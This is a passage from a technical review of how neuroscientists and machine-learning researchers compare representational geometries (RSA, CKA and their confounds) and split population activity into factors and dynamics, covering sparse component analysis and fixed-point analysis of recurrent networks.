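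The recordings came from earlier experiments, so the monkeys and people never saw the added pixels. On the original pictures, the patch networks scored poorly against the monkeys. The experiments therefore prove that dissimilar systems can get a high score, but not that any published score arose this way. Dujmović and colleagues admit this, although elsewhere they call the mistaken inference "probable", which goes further than their evidence. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal such a confound, because every part of the data contains it.

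### Features that dominate the distances

A score can also mislead when both systems do share something, if what they share dominates the distances. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which small networks received lists of zeros and ones and had to report two independent properties of each list. One property was an easy, linear function of the input, and the other was a complicated nonlinear function. The networks learned to report both without error on new lists. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%.

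The output layer can make up for this by giving the weaker signal larger weights, but an RDM contains no such correction. Suppose each property has its own direction in the hidden layer and the easy one has ten times the variance. Ignoring everything else in the layer, the linear CKA between this network and one that computes only the easy property is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

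and with a network that computes only the hard property it is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10. Lampinen and colleagues show the same pattern with RSA. The networks that computed both properties looked almost like the easy-only networks and very unlike the hard-only ones.

The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and the properties they learn first account for more of the variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. But a nonlinear property can also have several incompatible representations. XOR, for example, is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might compute it with a unit that detects "the first but not the second" and a unit that detects "the second but not the first". Another might have a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", and subtract the second from the first. The first network gives the inputs (0, 0)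 and (1, 1) the same pattern, while the second gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pattern. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn either representation into the other, even though both networks compute XOR correctly.

This undermines the noise ceiling, which treats whatever subjects don't share as noise. If two people carry out a computation in incompatible formats, the ceiling will be low, and a model could reach it without doing the computation. Similarly, in the experiments, networks trained on several hard tasks matched a network trained on easy tasks better than they matched each other, even though the easy-task network couldn't do the hard tasks. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks. It is not yet known whether brains have them.

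### Similarity that comes from the timing of a task

In fMRI, the schedule of the experiment can create an orderly RDM from data with no signal. The blood response peaks about six seconds after the neurons' activity, so responses to successive events overlap. Researchers separate them with a regression,

$$Y = X\beta + \epsilon$$

where $Y$ holds the scans over time, each column of $X$ is the expected time course of the response to one condition, $\beta$ holds the activity patterns and $\epsilon$ is noise. The estimated patterns are

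$$\hat\beta = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \epsilon$$

The noise term contains $X$, so the errors in two patterns are related if the conditions' time courses are. In the simplest case, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ that is independent from one scan to the next, the errors have covariance $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. For two columns of length 1 with overlap $r$,

$$(X^\top X)^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -r \\ -r & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

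With an overlap of 0.5 between two conditions, patterns estimated from pure noise will tend to correlate at −0.5, so an RDM would show the conditions as especially far apart. Real fMRI noise drifts slowly, which changes the bias without removing it.

*Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the effect can be. In an earlier experiment, people had made decisions about overlapping pictures of faces and houses. The task had 16 conditions, some of which often followed certain others, and these transitions divided the conditions into three groups. RSA of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, showed the same three groups, as if the region represented the structure of the task. But when the researchers ran the same analysis on random numbers, the resulting similarity matrix explained 84% of the variance in the one from the brain,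 give or take 12 points, excluding the diagonal. Correlating raw scans of people at rest, labelled afterwards with the task's schedule, also produced spurious structure, so skipping the regression didn't solve the problem.

Randomising the order of conditions reduces the overlap between particular pairs, but some tasks need a fixed order. Another remedy is to compare patterns only across separate runs, as the cross-validated distances described earlier do. Using separate runs also helps when comparing brain regions. Regions share fluctuations unrelated to the stimuli, and these can make their RDMs look alike if both RDMs come from the same trials.

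This isn't possible for questions about conditions within a single run, so Cai and colleagues developed Bayesian RSA for them. It estimates the covariance of the patterns directly from the scans, instead of estimating the patterns first and then comparing them. To do this, it models the noise in each voxel and averages over all the patterns that could have produced the data. This greatly reduces the bias, though some remains if the signal is very weak.

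### The same function with a different geometry

Low scores are just as easy to misread. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four model neurons that encode a direction $x$ on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and neuron $i$ responds with

$$h_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(x - \theta_i)\big), \qquad \theta_i = (i-1)\,90^\circ + \varphi$$

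The offset $\varphi$ rotates all four tuning curves together, and nothing about the circle makes one offset better than another.

Every offset also allows perfect decoding. The first and third neurons prefer opposite directions, so one of them is always silent and the difference between them is $h_1 - h_3 = \cos(x - \varphi)$. In the same way, $h_2 - h_4 = \sin(x - \varphi)$. These two numbers give the direction relative to the offset, and a readout that rotates them by $\varphi$ recovers $x$ exactly:

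$$\cos x = \cos\varphi\,(h_1 - h_3) - \sin\varphi\,(h_2 - h_4)$$

$$\sin x = \sin\varphi\,(h_1 - h_3) + \cos\varphi\,(h_2 - h_4)$$

The activity patterns nevertheless change in a way that no rotation can undo.

| Stimulus | Pattern at $\varphi = 0^\circ$ | Pattern at $\varphi = 45^\circ$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
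| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

For offsets $\varphi$ from 0 to 90 degrees, the similarity of two neighbouring stimuli, measured by the dot product of their patterns, is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. It is 0 at an offset of 0 and rises to 0.5 at 45 degrees, where neighbours share one active neuron. Opposite stimuli always have a similarity of 0. At an offset of 0, every pair in the RDM has a squared distance of 2, so the RDM does not show that the stimuli form a circle. At 45 degrees, neighbours have a squared distance of 1 and opposites have a squared distance of 2, so the RDM shows the circle clearly. The linear CKA between the codes at these two offsets is 0.82. A researcher who got these results from two animals might conclude that only one of them represented the stimuli as a circle.

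The effect is weaker with more neurons. If $n$ is a multiple of four and the tuning curves keep their width, the similarity varies with the offset by at most $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$, which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for 16. Brains have far more neurons than that, but the effect returns if the tuning curves are narrow. It can also return if a large network behaves like a small one. In one simulation, training gradually aligned 15 units until they covered only four directions. In another, a penalty on activity, meant to imitate the energy neurons use to fire, silenced all but four units.

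Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among the networks with 15 active units, the CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91. A network's offset had no detectable relation to how well it reconstructed the images.

The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If an animal had to make especially fine distinctions near vertical, the offset could matter. A researcher who wants to know whether each stimulus has its own neuron also needs a measure that detects the change. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that two systems can have different RDMs without differing in what they can do, but they don't argue against using similarity matrices.

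### When RSA tracks function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, ask under what conditions networks with the same function must have the same geometry. They answer it exactly for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat y = W_2 h$$

For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $Q^{-1}$ undoes $Q$. But unless $Q$ only rotates the hidden patterns, the distances between them usually change. The hidden layer can also carry inputs that the task doesn't need, which the second layer ignores. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that made the hidden patterns trace the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly.

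So RSA can track function only if something else fixes the geometry. One constraint that does this keeps the hidden activity and the output weights as small as possible, and another keeps both sets of weights as small as possible. Under either constraint, the training data completely determine the similarity matrix, so any two networks that learn the same task under the same constraint have the same matrix. But the two constraints usually produce different matrices, so two networks can compute the same function under different constraints and score below 1.

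Unreliable connections may explain why real systems would obey such a constraint. Suppose a network has to reproduce its input using one weight before a hidden unit and one after. Weights of 1 and 1 will do, and so will 10 and 0.1. If random disturbances of variance $\sigma^2$ affect each weight independently, the product varies by

$$\sigma^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \sigma^4$$

For small disturbances, this is about $2\sigma^2$ with the balanced weights and $100\sigma^2$ with the unbalanced ones. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that the most robust networks are exactly those with the smallest hidden activity and output weights. Neither noise in the inputs nor the need to perform well on new data restricts the geometry in this way, so two networks with equal test accuracy can represent their inputs differently.

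The proofs cover only linear networks, but the same freedom exists in nonlinear ones. Braun and colleagues altered a trained network of 1,024 hidden ReLU units so that its activity formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave to any handwritten digit in the training set. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a picture. The network had a sensible geometry before the alteration, probably because training from small initial weights favours economical solutions. Economy doesn't always remove the freedom, though, since the penalty on activity in the ring simulations left the offset free to vary.

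### Which measures agree with behaviour

If function doesn't determine geometry, we need experiments to find out how well the two agree in ordinary trained networks. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models, a few of them untrained, on 20 sets of images. They used several measures to score how similar each pair of models was in its internal activity. They also trained a linear readout on each model and compared the readouts' answers and mistakes. By their standard, a good measure should rate two models as similar if they behave similarly.

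Procrustes distance did best, with an average correlation of 0.70 between similarity of activity and similarity of behaviour. The correlation was 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity (the kind of regression score that Brain-Score uses) and 0.22 for CCA. Linear predictivity did badly partly because regression is so flexible that it could predict the activity of untrained networks from that of trained ones.

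This ranking is useful, but it may partly reflect how easy it is to distinguish trained from untrained models. The behavioural measures separated those two groups very clearly but hardly separated convolutional networks from transformers. A similarity measure that also separates trained from untrained models will therefore score well, even if it distinguishes poorly between trained models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly coarse differences like these, and that a different kind of readout might change the results. Even the best correlation, 0.70, leaves about half of the variation in behavioural similarity unexplained.

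### Whether geometry can identify a mechanism

The philosopher Bojana Grujičić raised the same problem in 2024, arguing that RSA can't establish that an image network explains how the brain recognises objects. Different similarity measures match different aspects of the network and the brain, and she sees nothing in the method that offers a way to decide which aspects matter for recognition. A high score is therefore compatible with many accounts of the mechanism. She also thinks the networks are too simplified to explain even how recognition might work.

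Defenders of RSA treat the geometry as an idealisation, a description that leaves out detail on purpose. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen compare removing this detail to peeling a layer off an onion. The RDM leaves out which neuron carries which signal but keeps the information that a later stage could read from the population.

Dujmović and colleagues accept this part of the defence. They object that an RDM also leaves out which properties of the stimulus produced the distances, so it can't be used to distinguish a system that uses shape from one that uses the shine of a surface. This wouldn't matter if a representation got its meaning only from its relations to other representations in the same system. Shimon Edelman held that "representation is representation of similarities", and on this view two systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition. But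 the modulation effect is a problem even for this view, because the geometries of two systems may match for birds and bicycles and not for dogs and airplanes.

The idealisation works well for claims about geometry, such as the 2008 study's contrast between the inferior temporal and early visual cortex, and Grujičić's argument doesn't undermine those claims. She is right that a shared geometry doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism, as the pixel networks show. Her complaint that nothing can decide between measures seems too strong, because researchers can judge the measures by behaviour, as Bo and colleagues did. Some measures do better than others on that test, but a high score on even the best one doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

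### Making a comparison more informative

Williams advises reporting several measures, which helps most if they differ in kind, as RSA, Procrustes distance and a regression score do. Lampinen and colleagues warn that even then, most measures in use tend to give more weight to whatever produces the most variance. Dujmović and colleagues ask researchers to write that two systems have similar representational geometries, rather than that they are similar or have similar representations.

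Better stimuli do more than better measures to separate rival explanations. A set of balloons, light bulbs and dogs can't distinguish shape from shine, because balloons and bulbs are both round and glossy and dogs are neither. Adding a matt balloon and a porcelain dog would make the two explanations predict different distances. For models too complex to analyse this way, Tal Golan and colleagues developed controversial stimuli in 2020. These are images that a computer generates so that two networks classify them differently. People's judgements of these images can then match one network better than the other, even if the two networks agree on ordinary photographs.

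An intervention can expose a difference that RSA missed. Deleting the added pixel doesn't change the accuracy of a normally trained network but reduces the pixel network's accuracy to chance, however well their RDMs match. Interventions can also miss things, because researchers usually choose what to alter from the results of regression, clustering or RSA, and so may never test a feature with little variance. In the two-property network, someone who removed the easy direction would see the answers about the easy property fail and might stop there. They would have to check both outputs to find that the network still answered the hard question correctly.

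## Splitting population activity into separate factors and dynamics

An RDM describes the geometry of a population's activity without dividing the activity into parts. Neuroscientists who want parts usually look for factors, which are signals that many neurons share. They estimate each factor as a weighted combination of the neurons' activity over time. A neuron in a monkey's motor cortex may fire while the animal prepares to reach, during the reach and while it holds the target, so no single stage is a good label for the neuron. A factor might be active during only one of these stages.

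### Principal components and the rotation problem

Most of these methods start from a table $X$ with a row for each of $T$ moments and a column for each of $N$ neurons, and approximate it by the product of two smaller tables:

$$X \approx ZV$$

$Z$ contains the activity of $K$ factors at each moment, and $V$ contains the weight of each factor on each neuron. $K$ is usually much smaller than $N$. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each neuron's average and then finds the $K$ perpendicular directions that reconstruct $X$ with the smallest squared error. These directions also capture the most variance.

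But a good reconstruction doesn't settle what the factors are. If $R$ is any rotation, then $RR^\top = I$, and so

$$(ZR)(R^\top V) = ZV$$

Rotating the factors and their weights to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so infinitely many sets of factors fit the data equally well. Musacchio (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, calls this the rotation problem.

Suppose one factor is active while a monkey prepares to reach and another while it moves. Both factors are positive for reaches to the right and negative for reaches to the left. The preparation factor has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two neurons, and the movement factor has weights of 0.6 and −0.8. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees produces a mixed pair, with weights of (0.99, −0.14) and (−0.14, −0.99).

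| Moment | Two neurons, relative to average | Separate factors | Mixed factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing, right | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Preparing, left | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Moving, right | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Moving, left | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) |

Both pairs rebuild the neurons' activity exactly, but each mixed factor is active during preparation and movement. PCA can't distinguish between the pairs, because the variance here is the same in every direction. If two factors have equal variance and even a slight positive correlation, the direction of greatest variance lies exactly halfway between them, so PCA returns their sum and difference instead of the separate factors. PCA does find the separate factors if they are uncorrelated, differ in variance and have perpendicular weights, but researchers rarely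 know in advance that all three conditions hold.

### Assumptions that choose the axes

Researchers need a further assumption about the factors to pick one set of axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) makes the factors as statistically independent as possible. In the table, this selects the wrong pair of factors, even though independence seems a reasonable assumption for separate processes. If the four moments are equally common, the mixed factors are independent because all four combinations of their signs occur equally often. The separate factors are dependent because whenever one is active, the other is zero.

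Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every factor and weight to be zero or positive. This rules out most rotations of a solution, because they would make some values negative. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* notes that both NMF and ICA can split data into parts, whereas PCA usually gives holistic components. NMF can't represent a factor that raises a neuron's firing for reaches to the right and lowers it for reaches to the left.

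Other methods use labels from the task. In targeted dimensionality reduction, researchers regress each neuron's firing rate on task variables, such as the stimulus and the decision, and use the regression weights as axes. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to report which of two vibrations on a fingertip had the higher frequency. The two targeted axes, one for the first vibration and one for the decision, explained only 22% of the variance, while the first six principal components explained 69%. Neither method fully separated the stimulus from the decision.

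Demixed PCA is their attempt to combine the advantages of the two. It begins by splitting each neuron's activity into averages. Suppose a neuron fires at 4 spikes per second if the first vibration is slow and the monkey chooses left, 8 for slow and right, 6 for fast and left, and 14 for fast and right. The average is 8. The vibration shifts the rate by 2 in either direction, the decision shifts it by 3, and the remaining shift of 1 depends on the combination. Doing this for every neuron and moment gives a table $X_\phi$ for each influence $\phi$. With neurons now in the rows, demixed PCA minimises

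$$\sum_\phi \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2$$

where $D_\phi$ compresses the full activity into a few components and $F_\phi$ expands them to rebuild only the part due to $\phi$. PCA uses the same directions for both steps. Using different ones helps when influences overlap. If the stimulus moves two neurons along (1, 1) and the passage of time moves them along (1, 0), reading only the second neuron ignores time completely, and expanding the result along (1, 1) still recovers the stimulus's effect on both neurons. The labels limit the method, since demixed PCA can separate only influences that the experimenter has thought to label.

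A third kind of assumption concerns how activity changes. Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues introduced jPCA in 2012 to look for rotation in the motor cortex during reaching. They fitted

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Mz, \qquad M^\top = -M$$

to the leading principal components $z$. The condition on $M$ means that $z^\top M z = 0$, so the activity's distance from the origin can't change and it can only circle. They found planes in which activity rotated in the same direction for nearly all reaches. But jPCA always returns the best rotation available, however poor, so researchers must compare its fit with that of an unrestricted $M$. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues also showed in 2019 that neurons that simply peak one after another will produce rotations.

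Tensor methods use the fact that an experiment has many trials. They keep the data as a three-way block of neurons, times and trials instead of joining all the trials end to end. Onken, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Using Matrix and Tensor Factorizations for the Single-Trial Analysis*, used such factorisations to separate which neurons fire together from when they fire. Alex Williams and colleagues later made a version called tensor component analysis popular in neuroscience. It approximates the response of neuron $n$ at time $t$ on trial $k$ as

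$$x_{ntk} \approx \sum_r w_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, a_{kr}$$

so each factor $r$ has a fixed set of neurons, a fixed time course and a strength that varies between trials. This usually removes the rotation problem. If factors A and B have equal strength on one trial and A is twice as strong on the next, their mixture changes from $A + B$ to $2A + B$. Those two time courses have different shapes, so no single mixed factor can fit both trials.

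| Method | Assumption that chooses the axes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The axes that matter capture the most variance | Mixes correlated processes, and may leave small but important signals to late components |
| ICA | Factors are statistically independent | Processes that take turns aren't independent |
| NMF | Factors and weights are never negative | Misses signals that move firing both up and down |
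| Targeted dimensionality reduction | Task variables have linear effects on firing | Gives one axis per variable and leaves out most of the activity |
| Demixed PCA | The factors correspond to task labels | Mixes processes that the labels don't distinguish |
| jPCA | Activity rotates | Also finds rotations in simple sequences |
| Tensor component analysis | Only a factor's strength changes between trials | Distorts processes that start earlier or last longer on some trials |
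| Sparse component analysis | Factors are active at different times and have nearly perpendicular weights | Mixes processes that mostly overlap in time |

### Sparse component analysis

Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, which the journal *Neuron* published in 2026, start from the observation that separable computations don't always happen together. A monkey can prepare a reach for a long or short time, change the plan, or cancel it. If preparation and movement use different factors, there should be moments when only one set is active. Sparse component analysis (SCA) therefore looks for factors that are quiet much of the time. Leaving out two constant offsets, it minimises

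$$\lVert W(X - XUV) \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}} \lVert XU \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \lVert VV^\top - I \rVert^2$$

The factors are $Z = XU$, and the first term measures their error in reconstructing the neurons' activity. $W$ gives more weight to moments when the population is quiet, because otherwise the strong activity during movement would dominate the fit over weaker preparatory activity. The second term sums the absolute activity of every factor at every moment. The third penalises factors whose weights on the neurons aren't perpendicular. Each row of $V$ must have length 1. Otherwise, the program could reduce the second term by shrinking $Z$ and enlarging $V$, without changing the reconstruction.

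The table of reaches shows why the second term, the sparsity penalty, favours the separate factors. At every moment, the absolute values of the separate factors add up to 1, while those of the mixed factors add up to $0.71 + 0.71 \approx \sqrt{2}$. The two pairs fit the data equally well and both have perpendicular weights, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty. Sparse PCA, an older method with a similar name, instead penalises the weights, so that each factor involves few neurons. That would be a poor assumption for the motor cortex, where most neurons take part in several processes.

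SCA stops working when the processes overlap too much. Zimnik and colleagues put the limit at about 58%, and simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Suppose two processes each last one unit of time at strength 1, and overlap for a fraction $\tau$ of it. On the correct axes, the sum over time is 2 for any overlap. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, a moment with one active process contributes $\sqrt{2}$. A moment with both also contributes only $\sqrt{2}$, because all the activity then lies on one axis. At least one process is active for a time of $2 - \tau$, so the mixed axes have the smaller sum when

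$$\sqrt{2}\,(2 - \tau) < 2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \tau > 2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586$$

Beyond that point, SCA returns one factor for what the processes have in common and another for their difference. Zimnik and colleagues don't think this is a serious fault. They argue that if two processes nearly always coincide, a researcher has no good reason to call them separate until an experiment separates them in time.

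Without the third term, a program set to find too many factors can split one process into several factors, each active for a short time and with nearly the same weights. This happened when Zimnik and colleagues removed the term, and also when they used ICA.

### Reaching, cycling, worms and an artificial network

In the reaching experiment, monkeys saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, reached to the target, held it, and moved back to the centre when they chose. Zimnik and colleagues set the program to find eight factors in recordings of 124 neurons from one monkey, without giving it the start time of any stage. Each factor was active mainly before movement, during movement, or while the monkey held the target. Two were active before the outward reach. One of these was also active before the return, as was a third factor. Three were active during movement in both directions, and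 the other two during the hold. Results from the second monkey were similar.

PCA with the same weighting explained virtually the same amount of variance, so the quality of the fit gives no reason to prefer SCA's factors. Stronger evidence comes from comparing them with supervised factors, which the researchers obtained by dividing the trial into stages themselves. When they reconstructed each SCA factor from the supervised factors for a single stage, the average $R^2$ was 0.93. For PCA it was 0.79, close to the 0.72 for randomly rotated axes. A supervised analysis that separated only preparation from movement, as a researcher might have done before anyone knew about the posture factors, did worse than SCA. Demixed PCA found factors tuned to reach direction but mixed the stages, because direction was its label.

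The brain activity for outward and return reaches overlaps a good deal, but not completely. The overlap looked complete when the researchers requested only eight factors, but when they requested 24, the two movements shared some factors and not others. A separate measure of how far two sets of activity use the same dimensions, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.43 for outward and return reaches and 0.1 for preparation and movement. In Northwestern Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity*, Joshua Glaser, one of the study's senior authors, says that the brain uses the same mechanism for both reaches, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

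In another task, monkeys turned a hand pedal for between half a cycle and seven cycles. SCA again found factors for preparation, movement and posture, and others that were active for about half a second before the monkey stopped. The same factors were active at corresponding moments in four-cycle and seven-cycle movements, and only the period of steady cycling differed in length. Each preparatory factor explained 1–2% of the variance that the factors captured, so a researcher who looked only at the largest signals would probably have missed them.

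The monkeys also pedalled with the left arm, the right arm or both. Most neurons were active for either arm, but SCA found one set of factors for the left arm and another for the right, with almost none in common. When both arms moved, both sets were active, though more weakly than expected from the single-arm movements. A few other factors appeared only when both arms moved. This separation between the arms agrees with earlier supervised studies and suggests that the motor cortex builds two-armed movements largely from one-armed ones.

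The roundworm *C. elegans* is a different kind of test because many of its neurons have specific functions. Zimnik and colleagues analysed calcium imaging of 49 to 54 neurons in each of eight males during mating. Each factor's correlation with its best-matching behaviour averaged 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for PCA. The factor for turning had a large weight on PVV, a neuron that earlier work had shown to drive turning. Unlike in the monkeys, the factors here largely correspond to what individual neurons do.

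Finally, they applied SCA to an artificial network of 128 units that Laura Driscoll and colleagues had trained on 15 tasks. Most units were active in many of the tasks. One SCA factor followed the relevant stimulus, whichever of two input channels it came through. Another followed the decision. In one pair of tasks, the network had to remember a direction, then report that direction in one task and its opposite in the other. During the delay, the decision factor took opposite values in the two tasks, so it represented the coming answer and not the remembered stimulus. A third factor changed abruptly at the signal to respond, in much the same way in every task.

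### How much the factors establish

A method designed to find sparse factors might find them even where none exist. To test this, Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA only to the waiting period before a reach, when preparatory activity is steady and shouldn't divide into early and late factors. SCA didn't divide the activity any more than PCA did. They report that they never found a false division. Their plausible explanation is that when no sparse factors exist, making the factors sparser usually worsens the reconstruction more than it reduces the penalty. They worry more that SCA will miss real divisions. When they used only 20 neurons from the reaching data, some noisy factors were active during both preparation and movement.

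Some other methods come close to SCA. On a version of the reaching data, PCA followed by varimax rotation, which also favours sparse factors, separated the stages fairly well. NMF separated them as sharply as SCA but captured much less of the activity. Musacchio simulated two overlapping processes and rotated the two principal components to minimise their summed absolute activity, which raised the average correlation with the true processes from about 0.63 to about 0.85. Much of SCA's advantage therefore comes from assuming sparsity, and the optimisation method matters less.

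Researchers name the factors by interpreting their activity. A factor that is active before the monkey stops pedalling might prepare the stop or carry it out, and the recordings don't distinguish these possibilities. Zimnik and colleagues suggest telling the monkey where to stop before giving an unpredictable signal to do so, which would separate preparation from execution in time. Even if a factor is named correctly, later neurons might not use it, just as they might not use a variable that researchers can decode.

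The number of factors in a brain area also depends on what the animal is doing. Researchers have often estimated that motor cortex activity during reaching varies along only 10 to 12 dimensions. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in another while the animals pushed on a fixed handle to match a changing target force. Although the task had only one direction of force, more than 75 principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance in the cortex, compared with four for the motor units in the muscles. They report that groups of factors became active for particular ways of controlling the force and were otherwise silent. The study shares a senior author with the SCA study and also uses SCA, so it isn't independent support for the method, but the count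 of principal components doesn't rely on SCA.

SCA finds fewer factors than there are neurons, and the factors' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. Sparse autoencoders for language models use a similar sparsity penalty but learn more features than there are units.

### Fixed points

The time course of a factor describes how activity changed but doesn't explain why it changed that way. For a recurrent network, whose units feed back on one another, the explanation lies in a rule

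$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x, u)$$

that gives the rate of change of the network's state $x$, its current activity pattern, under the input $u$. Instead of a group of units, the component in this kind of explanation can be a feature of the rule, such as a state at which the network comes to rest.

A single unit that excites itself is enough to show how this works. Suppose

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \tanh(2x)$$

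The first term makes activity decay, and the second is the unit's input from itself, which levels off at 1 and −1. At $x = 0.5$ the rate of change is $-0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26$, so activity rises. At $x = 1.2$ it is $-1.2 + 0.98 = -0.22$, so activity falls. The two terms cancel near 0.96, which is a fixed point. The other two fixed points are at 0 and near −0.96.

The slope of the rule at each fixed point determines whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks. The slope is $-1 + 2\,[1 - \tanh^2(2x)]$. At ±0.96 it is about −0.83, so small disturbances shrink and the unit returns to the fixed point. At 0 it is +1, so any small disturbance grows until the unit reaches one of the other two points. The unit therefore stores one bit, because it stays near 0.96 or −0.96 after the input has gone. An input can flip it by pushing it past 0. An input of 0.2 can't flip it from −0.96 however long it lasts,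 because the pull back toward −0.96 reaches about 0.27 on the way to 0. If the self-connection had a strength of 0.5 instead of 2, the only fixed point would be 0, and the unit would return there after any input ended.

No one can solve for the fixed points of a large network by hand, so in 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed finding them numerically. Researchers hold the input constant, start from many states that the network visits while doing its task, and adjust each state to minimise

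$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert F(x, u) \rVert^2$$

States where $q$ reaches zero are fixed points. States where it becomes very small but not zero are slow points, where activity lingers long enough to matter for the task. Near each one, the researchers replace the rule with a linear approximation,

$$\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} \approx J\,\delta x, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}$$

where $\delta x$ is a small displacement. The eigenvalues of $J$ do the job of the slope above. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, displacements shrink. With a positive one they grow, and with one near zero they persist. Complex eigenvalues produce oscillation.

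*Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) describes how fixed points are usually arranged in a network that must remember three independent bits. Eight stable points sit at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of bits. The saddle points between them are stable in some directions and unstable in others, and the unstable directions run along the edges of the cube. An input that changes one bit moves the state from one corner to an adjacent one.

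Fixed-point analysis requires knowing the rule $F$. Researchers can calculate $F$ from the weights of an artificial network, but for a brain they have to fit a model to recordings. Any fixed points they then find belong to the model and may not exist in the brain.

### Selecting the relevant evidence

In 2013 Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used this kind of analysis to interpret recordings from monkeys' brains. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots and, depending on a cue, reported either the main direction of motion or the main colour. Using targeted dimensionality reduction, the researchers found both motion and colour in prefrontal activity in both contexts, at similar strength. This suggests that the brain does not block the irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, where the decision forms.

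They trained a recurrent network on the same task and examined its fixed points. In each context, the network had a line of approximate fixed points, called a line attractor. Activity could rest anywhere along the line, and its position recorded the evidence so far. Both kinds of evidence pushed the activity off the line, but after it relaxed back, only the relevant kind had changed its position along the line.

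Three equations can reproduce the idea. Let $x_1$ be the position along the line, and let $x_2$ and $x_3$ hold recent motion and colour evidence. When motion is relevant,

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = -x_3$$

A pulse of motion sets $x_2$ to 1. This value then decays as $e^{-t}$, and $x_1$ rises by $\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,dt = 1$. A pulse of colour also decays but leaves $x_1$ unchanged. When colour is relevant, the first equation becomes $dx_1/dt = x_3$ and the two pulses swap effects. A decoder would find both kinds of evidence in both contexts, although only the relevant kind affects the decision.

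In general, a pulse $u$ moves the decision by the dot product $s \cdot u$. Mante and colleagues called $s$ the selection vector. In the example, $s$ is $(1, 1, 0)$ when motion is relevant and $(1, 0, 1)$ when colour is, so the context selects the evidence by changing $s$. This was a new explanation for how the prefrontal cortex might ignore information that it clearly receives. The network's activity resembled the monkeys', but that doesn't show that the monkeys' brains change $s$. A context could instead change $u$, the way the evidence enters the area, and produce the same decision.

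### Motifs shared across tasks

Because brains don't learn each task with a new network, Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and Sussillo analysed single networks that were each trained on 15 tasks, including the network that Zimnik and colleagues later studied with SCA. They reported in 2024 that the networks reused "dynamical motifs", which are arrangements of fixed points and the activity around them that carry out one step of a computation. For example, tasks that required remembering an angle used the same ring attractor, a circle of stable points with one point for each angle. The fly's heading circuit appears to use a ring attractor too.

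Qian and Pehlevan explain how a network can use such a ring to remember an angle and then report it. During the delay, the ring lies in directions that the output weights don't read out, so the network can hold the angle without reporting it. At the signal to respond, the ring rotates into directions that the output weights read out.

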